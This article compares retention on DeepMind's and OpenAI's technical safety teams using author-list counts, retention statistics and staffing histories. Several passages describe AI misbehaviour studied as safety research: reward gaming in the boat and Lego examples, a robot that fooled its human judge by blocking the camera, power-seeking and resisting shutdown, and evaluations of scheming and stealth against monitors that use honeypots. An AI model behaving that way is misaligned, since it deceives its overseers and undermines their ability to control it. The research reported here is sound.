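# Staff retention on DeepMind's technical safety team compared with turnover on OpenAI's

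## The two companies and their safety teams

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each has had a technical safety team since about 2016. The researchers and engineers on these teams work to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm, and they are separate from the staff who handle policy, ethics or content moderation. Much of their work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

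Several early members of DeepMind's safety group stayed for many years, while OpenAI lost much of its safety staff in 2020 and 2021, and again in 2024. The contrast became less clear in 2026, when some of DeepMind's safety researchers resigned publicly and OpenAI dismissed three of its own.

### DeepMind and OpenAI in outline

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier, so the idea that AI might one day surpass people was present from the start. The company needed a wealthy backer to pay for staff and computing power, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined laboratory builds Google's Gemini models and had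 about 6,000 employees in 2025.

Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was its only chief executive for the first ten years of its safety team, until August 2026. That month Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over the daily running. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

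OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research on a larger scale, and the nonprofit kept control. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's board and held 26% of its shares when the change took effect. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Formally, OpenAI's safety researchers have always worked under a charity, whereas DeepMind's have worked for a unit of a large public company.

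### What technical safety researchers studied

In the late 2010s both companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. A person specifies what earns the reward, and the agent optimises exactly what is specified, which may differ from what the person wanted.

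OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress round the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average, without needing to finish the race.

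DeepMind's researchers used the same boat as an example. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over, without stacking it on the blue one. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

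Researchers study these seemingly trivial cases because a small mistake in the goal can do more damage in a more capable system. A strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. In the extreme case, a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. That step from toy games to severe harm was a prediction in 2020, and people who thought it far-fetched had little reason to join a safety team.

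*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, posted by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna under the username Vika (2018), introduced a scheme by her colleagues Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification covers badly written goals, as in the boat and Lego block examples. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving well when conditions change or somebody attacks it, and assurance means that people can monitor and control a system while it runs.

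Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) turned such ideas into experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test environments for eight safety problems. The problems included whether an agent lets people interrupt it, causes needless side effects on the way to its goal, or behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Each environment had a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden performance score that measured what the designers wanted. The researchers classed a problem as one of specification when the two differed, and as one of robustness when they matched but the agent still did badly. They tested two of the best learning agents of the time, and neither handled the environments satisfactorily.

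This research used ordinary machine learning methods. It required good researchers and modest amounts of computing power, and it produced papers that anybody could read. A person who could do it at DeepMind could also do it at OpenAI.

### The joint paper of 2017

For a time the two groups worked together. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) proposed avoiding badly written goals by having the agent learn its goal from people's judgements. Three of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg).

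The method runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a game or controls a simulated robot. Occasionally, a person watches two one- or two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the one that looks closer to the desired result. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent trains to raise that predicted score. The predictor allows for some noise in people's choices. It converts the gap between two clips' total scores into a probability that a person will prefer one, much as a gap in Elo ratings gives the chance that one chess player will beat another.

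A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) mentions that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand and got a less elegant flip. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training with the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In Qbert, the agent that learned from human feedback never got past the first level.

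The old problem also came back in new forms. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that the human judge thought it had succeeded. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, described a Pong agent that hit the ball back and forth indefinitely, without trying to win the point, after people stopped giving feedback early in its training. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

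The companies published separate accounts of the work a day apart. DeepMind said that it had a team dedicated to technical AI safety and called the research part of an "ongoing collaboration" with the three OpenAI authors. OpenAI presented the paper as typical of its safety team's work, invited readers to apply for jobs, and said that the two organisations planned to keep working together. They collaborated again on a 2018 follow-up about combining preferences with demonstrations in Atari games (cited in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, 2023). Its authors include Leike and Legg from DeepMind and Amodei and Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI.

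Two papers with authors from both companies are stronger evidence of collaboration than company announcements, which present it in a good light. The papers show that the leading people in both groups wanted to solve the same problem and agreed on how to approach it. They are much weaker evidence of what either company was like as an employer. The authors thanked both companies for a "supportive research environment", but such thanks are conventional.

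OpenAI staff later applied this research to language models, using human preferences to train them first to summarise text and then to follow instructions. The technique became a standard step in building commercial chatbots, and product teams wanted the skills of people whom the companies had hired to work on distant risks.

### How the teams changed

DeepMind's safety group formed in 2016 around Legg, a founder of the company who also worked on the research. Leike and Krakovna were among its early members. By 2022 the work had split between two teams. The Alignment Team, under Rohin Shah, looked for new approaches and ran many small projects at once. Its members were largely free to choose their topics if they could explain how a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Scalable Alignment Team, under Irving, who had by then moved from OpenAI, tried to make the most promising approaches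 work on the largest language models. One of its main ideas was to have AI systems criticise their own answers or debate one another, so that a human judge could supervise a system that knew more than the judge did.

By early 2025 these two teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, and Legg was its executive sponsor, the senior manager who backs a team within the company. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe ASAT as DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In July 2026 its work included monitoring AI agents' actions, reading the reasoning models write before answering, studying models' internal workings, and assessing severe risks from new models before and after release.

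The work of DeepMind's safety team has changed a good deal. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the product. Someone who joined in 2017 to build small test environments and stayed until 2026 would have done several quite different jobs for the same employer.

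The leadership of OpenAI's safety work has been less continuous. Its 2017 safety team centred on Amodei and Christiano. Both had left by early 2021, Amodei to start the rival company Anthropic with a group of colleagues. Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021 and rebuilt an alignment team, which worked on training language models to follow instructions. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work on aligning future superhuman AI, and put Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, in charge of it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

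John Schulman, another co-founder, then took over the alignment research, but he left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI divided its remaining safety work among several groups. It also created a company-wide role, head of mission alignment, which covered more than technical research. Joshua Achiam still held that role when OpenAI presented its new corporate structure in October 2025.

Changes of leadership are a better guide to turnover than changes of name, since companies often reorganise and DeepMind renamed its teams too. DeepMind's team leads changed over the years, but Legg, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was still the safety team's sponsor in 2025. OpenAI's alignment research lost its leaders three times in under four years. One of those leaders, Leike, had started at DeepMind, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, so the two companies were hiring from the same small pool of people.

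## What counts as retention, and how large the difference is

Leadership changes give only a rough idea of how many people left, because a company can lose the head of a team and keep everyone else. A proper count starts with a fixed group of people and checks later how many still work there.

Retention is the share of such a group that the company still employs at a later date:

*retention = members still employed at the later date ÷ members at the start*

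Turnover counts every departure in a period, whether the leaver was in the original group or joined last month, and divides by the average number of staff:

*turnover = departures ÷ ((staff at start + staff at end) ÷ 2)*

Suppose a team of ten hires 30 people in a year and five of the new hires leave. The team ends the year with 35 people, so turnover is 5 ÷ 22.5 (the average headcount), or 22%, and retention of the original ten is 100%. If the five who left had all been from the original ten, turnover would still be 22% but retention would be 50%. OpenAI has grown very quickly, so its turnover could look moderate even if most of an early group left. Retention is the better measure for a claim about people who stayed for years.

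Retention also falls with time at any employer. If a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year, 81% of the original group is left after two years and 66% after four. A fair comparison therefore uses the same interval for both groups.

### What counts as leaving

People who leave a safety team may stay at the company, or leave it and keep working in the field. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That counts as zero retention for the team but full retention for the company. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that in August Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, so those people left DeepMind but stayed at Google. The counts below exclude both groups because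 neither was a technical safety team in the narrow sense.

Irving, who had already moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, later changed employers again without leaving the field. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls leaving DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and says he will next start a nonprofit for alignment research. When he joined the institute, he thought he was giving up technical research to advise on policy. He has since decided that independent research has far more scope than he assumed. He might have been counted as a loss to technical safety work in 2023, but would not be in 2026. His earlier move to DeepMind counts as a departure from OpenAI and a hire for DeepMind, and Leike's move in the opposite direction counts the other way round.

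People also leave for different formal reasons. In May 2024 Leike announced that he had resigned, while OpenAI had fired his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, Fortune (2024) reported. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, whereas Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. A retention count includes all of these departures, whoever was right. A count of resignations alone would miss the dismissals, which may matter just as much to colleagues deciding whether to stay.

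Counting dissolved teams is a poor substitute for counting departures, because a company can dissolve a team before people leave, after they leave or without anyone leaving. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web. The mission alignment team ended with all its members still employed at the company.

Two teams can have the same retention rate even if one loses people gradually and the other loses them as a group. Under steady attrition, people leave one at a time for unrelated reasons, and a manager can replace each one before the next leaves. In a collective exit, several colleagues leave within months of each other for the same reason or to join the same new employer. If one team of twelve loses four people over four years and another loses four in a single spring, both lose the same number of staff, but the second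 may also lose its leaders, its unfinished projects and the people who would have trained replacements.

Measuring retention requires deciding how to count people who transfer from other teams. Alex Irpan had spent eight years on the robotics team when he switched to DeepMind's safety team in 2024. Those years count towards the company's retention, but his time on the safety team starts in 2024. Including his earlier years in the team's figures would make it look more stable than it was.

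Estimates of OpenAI's 2024 losses, including Daniel Kokotajlo's, also depend heavily on whether they count governance researchers. Kokotajlo himself worked on governance at OpenAI, and Fortune listed him with Leike, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner in its account of a safety exodus. Governance researchers may care about the same risks as technical staff and leave for the same reasons, but they are not technical staff. A count that includes them for OpenAI must include DeepMind's policy staff too.

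Finally, some people leave and later return. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024 and had returned by early 2026, as Platformer noted. Checking who is employed on a fixed date accounts for such returns, whereas counting departure announcements would record him as lost.

### Four groups of authors

A research paper's author list is a convenient way to define a group, because the list was complete before anybody knew who would stay. The counts, ranges and probabilities below are original calculations from four such lists, two from each company.

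The Gridworlds group is the eight people who wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presented DeepMind's small test environments. The comparison group, called the fine-tuning group, is the eight OpenAI staff who wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019). They used people's choices between pieces of text to train language models to write in a given style and to summarise.

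The other two groups are more recent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023) tested whether a weak model could usefully supervise a much stronger one. All twelve authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper was a joint project of one group within the Superalignment team. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., July 2024) had strong models debate each other in front of a weaker judge. Its eleven authors, all at DeepMind, form the debate group.

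The check dates are two and four years after publication for the older groups and nine months after for the newer ones, with a last check in late 2026. A person counts as still there if dated records place them at the company either on both sides of the check date or close to it, and as gone if they had left by then. Everybody else is unknown. The lower end of each range is the figure if all the unknowns had left, and the upper end is the figure if they were all still there.

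| Group and check date | Still there | Gone | Unknown | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds (DeepMind), 2 years: November 2019 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 75–100% |
| Fine-tuning (OpenAI), 2 years: September 2021 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13–63% |
| Gridworlds (DeepMind), 4 years: November 2021 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38–88% |
| Fine-tuning (OpenAI), 4 years: September 2023 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 13–50% |
| Gridworlds (DeepMind), late 2026 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13–88% |
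| Fine-tuning (OpenAI), late 2026 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0–50% |
| Debate (DeepMind), 9 months: April 2025 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 64–100% |
| Weak-to-strong (OpenAI), 9 months: September 2024 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8–67% |
| Debate (DeepMind), late 2026 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9–100% |
| Weak-to-strong (OpenAI), late 2026 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8–67% |

Leike, who left in January 2021, is the only member of the Gridworlds group known to have left. Miljan Martic and Laurent Orseau were still publishing with DeepMind colleagues in 2020, which is evidence for the two-year check but not the four-year one. The status of Pedro Ortega and Andrew Lefrancq is unknown at every check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists Tom Everitt and Legg as authors. The paper appears among the company's safety work in *Google Deepmind*, and Krakovna's Bluesky account, vkrakovna, shared it in April 2025. Krakovna still described herself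 as a DeepMind research scientist on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. *Victoria Krakovna*, her profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, places her on ASAT, so she stayed with the safety team as well as the company.

OpenAI's fine-tuning group broke up sooner. Amodei and Tom Brown left to start Anthropic, and Christiano had also gone by early 2021. Irving was at DeepMind by 2022, but that doesn't establish where he worked in September 2021. Jeff Wu is the only one of the eight who was certainly still at OpenAI after four years, since he also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. It is unknown whether Alec Radford, Nisan Stiennon and Daniel Ziegler were still there.

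Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever, four of the twelve weak-to-strong authors, had left OpenAI by the end of May 2024, less than six months after publication. At DeepMind, six of the eleven debate authors also co-wrote the April 2025 paper, and János Kramár appears on the interpretability team's reports from the same year. A paper can come out months after an author has left, so some of these seven may have left earlier than their authorship suggests.

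Evidence for late 2026 is thin. In July, employees of several AI companies signed a public statement about slowing the development of advanced AI, and akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories and their employers in *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao signed as an OpenAI employee, and Krakovna and Shah signed as Google employees. Many people never sign such statements, so a missing name doesn't show that someone had left. The statement also helps confirm that some people who had left OpenAI had not returned. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi listed Amodei and Leike among the signatories from Anthropic, and Simon Willison gave Sutskever's company as Safe Superintelligence.

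The gap is clearest after two years. DeepMind kept at least six of its eight Gridworlds authors and OpenAI kept at most five of its eight fine-tuning authors, so DeepMind kept more whatever happened to the authors whose status is unknown. Everitt may not belong in the group, because he also gave a university address in 2017, and Legg, as a founder, has unusual reasons to stay. Excluding both lowers DeepMind's minimum to 67%, just above OpenAI's maximum of 63%.

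After four years the ranges overlap, mainly because Martic's and Orseau's employment status becomes unknown. In the newer groups they overlap only between 64% and 67%. By late 2026 the DeepMind ranges are too wide to measure the gap. If we guess from the 2025 paper that Everitt and Legg are still at DeepMind, which is reasonable but unconfirmed, the bottom of the Gridworlds range rises from 13% to 38%.

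### Could the gap be chance?

Every employer loses some staff, and a small group can lose several by chance. Fisher's exact test is designed for small groups like these. It gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one if the company made no difference and departures fell on people at random.

The newer groups make a good example. Suppose that everyone not known to have left after nine months was still there:

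| | Still there | Gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weak-to-strong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| DeepMind, debate | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 19 | 4 | 23 |

The test holds the totals fixed and asks in how many ways four departures could fall on 23 people. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n. There are C(23, 4) = 8,855 ways to choose the four leavers. If k of them come from OpenAI, the other 4 − k come from DeepMind, and the probability is

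*P(k) = C(12, k) × C(11, 4 − k) ÷ C(23, 4)*

| Leavers from OpenAI | Leavers from DeepMind | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 330 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,980 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 3,630 | 41.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 2,420 | 27.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 495 | 5.6% |

The actual split, with all four leavers at OpenAI, has a probability of 5.6%. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, also counts any other split that is no more likely. The only one is all four leavers at DeepMind, which has a probability of 3.7%. Adding the two gives a p-value of 9.3%. This is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

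The eleven authors whose status is unknown matter far more than that near miss. If DeepMind's four had all left and OpenAI's seven had all stayed, each company would have lost four people, and the p-value would be 100%. If DeepMind's four had all stayed and OpenAI's seven had all left, the p-value would be about 0.001%. Finding out whether those eleven stayed or left would do more to settle the question than any refinement of the statistics.

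Even with complete records, groups of eight are too small to show much about retention. Suppose one company kept six of eight people and the other kept two of eight, a threefold difference. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 13%. If the first company had kept seven, the p-value would be 4%, so one person staying or leaving can determine whether the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the true chance of staying were 75% at one company and 25% at the other, a comparison of two groups of eight would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. A study this small that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the companies have similar retention.

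A more basic problem is that the test assumes people leave independently of one another, which they plainly did not do here. Leike announced his resignation immediately after Sutskever, his co-leader. Counting their resignations as one decision leaves three departures among eleven units at OpenAI and none among eleven at DeepMind, which raises the p-value from 9% to 21%.

If the correlation between any two group members' decisions is ρ, a rough statistical correction treats n people as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for these teams, but at a modest value of 0.2, the twelve weak-to-strong authors would count as about four people. The fine-tuning group has the same problem, since Amodei and Brown both left for the same new company, Anthropic.

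People who leave a team together have usually reacted to the same events, so their departures are not independent. This is a reason to distrust the p-value, but the departures are still real, and an explanation has to cover the events behind them. The group's departure is closer to one large loss than to a dozen small ones, and one loss is little evidence of how often the next will happen.

### Choosing whom to count

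Counting only people already well known for staying is the easiest way to produce a striking contrast with OpenAI. For Everitt, Krakovna and Legg from the Gridworlds paper, retention after four years is 100%. For the paper's full author list, it could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. That list includes Lefrancq and Ortega, who aren't remembered for either staying or leaving.

At OpenAI the bias runs in the other direction. Resignations make news, so press reports on its safety staff will mostly cover people who resigned. Wu was at OpenAI for more than four years after the 2019 paper, but an account based on departures would leave him out. The unequal attention also affects the author counts, because someone whose departure from DeepMind goes unreported is counted as unknown, while someone whose departure from OpenAI is widely reported is counted as gone. Treating the unknowns as stayers, as the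 worked example did, therefore probably overstates DeepMind's retention.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of paper. The weak-to-strong paper came out five months before its team's leaders resigned, and the fine-tuning paper about a year before Amodei left. Both were leading OpenAI alignment papers in their years, so they are natural choices, but anyone choosing them now knows about the departures. Author lists also include people whose main job was something else. Radford was known chiefly for building language models, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.

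Old papers also leave out newer staff, so counts based on them miss those people's departures. Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind in July 2026 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*), and two more of its researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned that September (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). None of the three is in either DeepMind group, and the three researchers OpenAI fired in October are not in either of its groups, so these departures would not change the numbers in the table.

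### Safety staff and their colleagues

A difference in retention between the safety teams might only reflect a difference between the companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of employees at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta were still there at the end of their second year. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) instead described them as "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had barely started and would push the figures up.

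The definition is sound, but the data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may update late. The data may also omit former Google Brain staff who still listed Google as their employer, because SignalFire needed each laboratory to have its own LinkedIn page and Brain merged with DeepMind just after the hiring window.

If staff leave at a constant rate, SignalFire's figures imply that about 12% of DeepMind's staff and 18% of OpenAI's leave each year. The difference is moderate. After four years, a group of eight would on average keep about five members at DeepMind and between three and four at OpenAI.

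The older author groups can be compared directly with these figures, because both cover two years. At SignalFire's rate, DeepMind would have kept about 6.2 of its eight Gridworlds authors, and it kept between six and eight. OpenAI would have kept 5.4 of its eight fine-tuning authors, and it kept between one and five. The weak-to-strong group also lost more people than expected. At least four of the twelve left in nine months, compared with 1.7 at OpenAI's company-wide rate. If each of the twelve had independently been as likely to leave as a typical employee, the chance of losing at least four would have been about 7%.

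OpenAI's safety staff left faster than their colleagues, while DeepMind's safety staff stayed about as long as expected for DeepMind employees. This result is tentative because SignalFire followed new hires, whereas the authors had already been employed for some time, and because its figures come from a period after the fine-tuning group broke up.

Later company-wide studies are harder to use. SignalFire's follow-up, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025), put DeepMind's parent, Google, among the companies best at keeping engineers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and young for their retention to be assessed easily.

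A year later the data company Zeki analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 5.7. These ratios mix departures with hiring. If two companies of 100 people each lose ten in a year, and one hires 57 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 5.7 and 2, though each lost the same share of its starting staff. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so some of the gap between their ratios comes from growth. The fall in DeepMind's own ratio is more worrying, although Zeki's figures do not separate a rise in departures from a slowdown in hiring.

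One of Zeki's counts does measure retention, using the same method as for the author groups above. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom had left by August 2026. That is 55% retention after about five years, and extending SignalFire's rate for DeepMind to five years gives 54%. The Gridworlds group's range after four years, 38% to 88%, includes both figures. On this evidence, DeepMind's safety researchers were no more likely to stay than its protein researchers.

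## Who stayed and who left at DeepMind

Some people from the first years of DeepMind's safety team still worked there in 2026, but one of its two leads from 2022 had left, and many of its members had joined since then. The team kept some researchers while changing what they studied, and a line of research continued after the person who led it had left.

### Four long-serving members

Dated records show that four of the team's best-known members were at DeepMind for long periods. Each start date below comes from the earliest record of that person at DeepMind, so they may have worked there longer.

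| | At DeepMind by | Latest dated record | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2010 | July 2026 | 15 years |
| Victoria Krakovna | November 2017 | November 2026 | 9 years |
| Rohin Shah | late 2020 | July 2026 | 5½ years |
| Tom Everitt | late 2020 | June 2025 | 4½ years |

Krakovna has the most complete record because she described herself as a DeepMind research scientist in November 2026, which is more recent than anything available for the other three. Her MATS profile is weaker evidence because it has no date and may be out of date. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, for example, describes Engels as a DeepMind researcher, though he left in August 2026.

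Everitt's time at DeepMind is harder to date. He listed a university address on the Gridworlds paper, so it is unclear when he became a regular employee. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, identified him with DeepMind when he and Ryan Carey founded a working group on agents' incentives in late 2020. Everitt (2025) described himself on Bluesky as an AGI safety researcher at DeepMind and was posting about his papers that June. He may well still be there, but no later record confirms it.

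These four are known partly because they stayed, so their careers are a poor guide to how long people usually stayed. They do show that a researcher could spend many years at DeepMind on much the same problem.

### From side effects to scheming

Krakovna's early work dealt with agents that cause damage on the way to a goal. In one of the Gridworlds environments, a box stands in the agent's path. The agent can take a short route that jams the box in a corner permanently, or a longer one that leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The visible reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, so it favours the shorter route. The hidden performance score penalises the agent for doing something it can't undo.

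She also worked on specification gaming and on power-seeking, the tendency of systems with very different goals to acquire resources or resist shutdown because doing so helps them achieve those goals. She and her colleagues Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar entered a prize competition on how to make a model report what it knows.

By 2025 she was studying language models. That July she introduced a paper on Bluesky (@vkrakovna) about whether current models are capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals nobody intended them to have. The paper tests two abilities a schemer would need, stealth (acting without a monitor noticing) and situational awareness (knowing facts about its own position, such as whether somebody is watching it). DeepMind used these evaluations when assessing severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, according to Shah and Farquhar.

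MATS lists honeypots as part of Krakovna's current work. They test whether a model that can scheme is inclined to. Researchers give the model an apparent chance to sabotage something and record whether it does. Models often recognise artificial tests, so ASAT builds its honeypots from real uses of the model. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these honeypots would catch a very competent schemer, but they think they could catch an early, clumsy one.

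These experiments clearly continue the first ones. Gridworlds included an environment that tested whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, and a honeypot tests nearly the same thing in a far more capable system. Krakovna could keep working on the same subject because it became more urgent as the models improved.

### From incentives to causal models

Everitt's research methods have changed less. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which he wrote with Carey, Legg and others, explains that they wanted a formal theory of agents' incentives because training can unintentionally reward an agent for avoiding correction or manipulating its users.

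A causal influence diagram represents an agent's situation as points joined by arrows. Some points are the agent's decisions, some are its rewards, and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. Take a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks:

*posts shown → user's opinions → clicks*

The system's decision can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the system's reward. Such a system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, even though nobody asked it to. A designer could remove this incentive by basing the reward on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's opinions would no longer increase the reward.

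A 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Legg gave rules for identifying four kinds of incentive from such diagrams. FHI described the rules as sound and complete, meaning that if a rule excludes an incentive, no system with that diagram has it, and if the rule allows the incentive, at least one such system does. The rules are reliable only if the diagram is accurate, and it is difficult to know which arrows to draw when the system is a large language model.

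In later papers, Everitt addressed part of this difficulty by studying what an observer can learn about an agent from its behaviour. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists several that he wrote with his colleague Jonathan Richens, including *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) and *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). The 2025 paper proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a world model, which is an internal picture of how the world responds to actions. It also proved that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices without assuming that the agent is highly rational.

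ASAT still had a causal alignment research area in July 2026. Its members were extending the world-model result and developing ways to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. The latest record of the research programme is therefore more recent than the latest record of Everitt himself. Shah and Farquhar do not name him, but their summary names hardly any individual researchers, so the omission is little evidence that he had left.

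### Leaders and newcomers

Legg is the only top leader who has stayed throughout. In July 2026 he was DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Turner, who had resigned, counted him among the senior staff who had stayed after Google signed a classified military contract.

Shah joined in late 2020, was leading the Alignment Team by 2022 and became one of ASAT's four leaders. In early 2025 he guessed that his views determined about half of the team's overall priorities, partly through formal authority and partly because colleagues found him persuasive or deferred to him. He called the figure completely made up. If it is even roughly right, his staying has done more to keep the team's work consistent than any ordinary member's.

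The leadership around Shah changed. Irving, who led the other safety team in 2022, left at the end of 2023. By August 2024 Shah shared the leadership with Dragan, Dafoe and Orr. Dragan also ran a larger safety organisation that included the staff who trained Gemini to behave safely. Dragan, Dafoe and Orr were all still leaders in early 2025, when the team last published a list.

ASAT's August 2024 update, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team had also grown, by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. A member said the team could reasonably be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on who was included. That range left out people working on present-day safety or on making models resistant to attack.

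Together, the two growth rates nearly doubled the team:

*1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90*

Working backwards gives a team of about 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023. Even if nobody left, nearly half of the members in August 2024 had been on the team for less than 20 months. If anyone left, the share of newcomers was higher, because their replacements were also new to the team. Some newcomers were experienced DeepMind staff from other teams, such as Irpan, who moved from robotics.

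These growth figures show that long service was unusual at ASAT by 2024, though they don't measure retention. Krakovna had at least six years of service by then, while a large minority of her colleagues, and possibly most, had been on the team for less than two.

The team was hiring again in early 2025, when Shah said a shortage of people was by far its biggest constraint, and it had open positions in July 2026. About ten members supervised roughly 50 outside researchers over the year to early 2025, which gave the team a way of finding recruits. Those researchers produced around 25 papers. Such a team can replace a junior researcher fairly easily, but it takes longer to replace somebody who knows why the team abandoned an approach five years ago.

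### Departures before 2026

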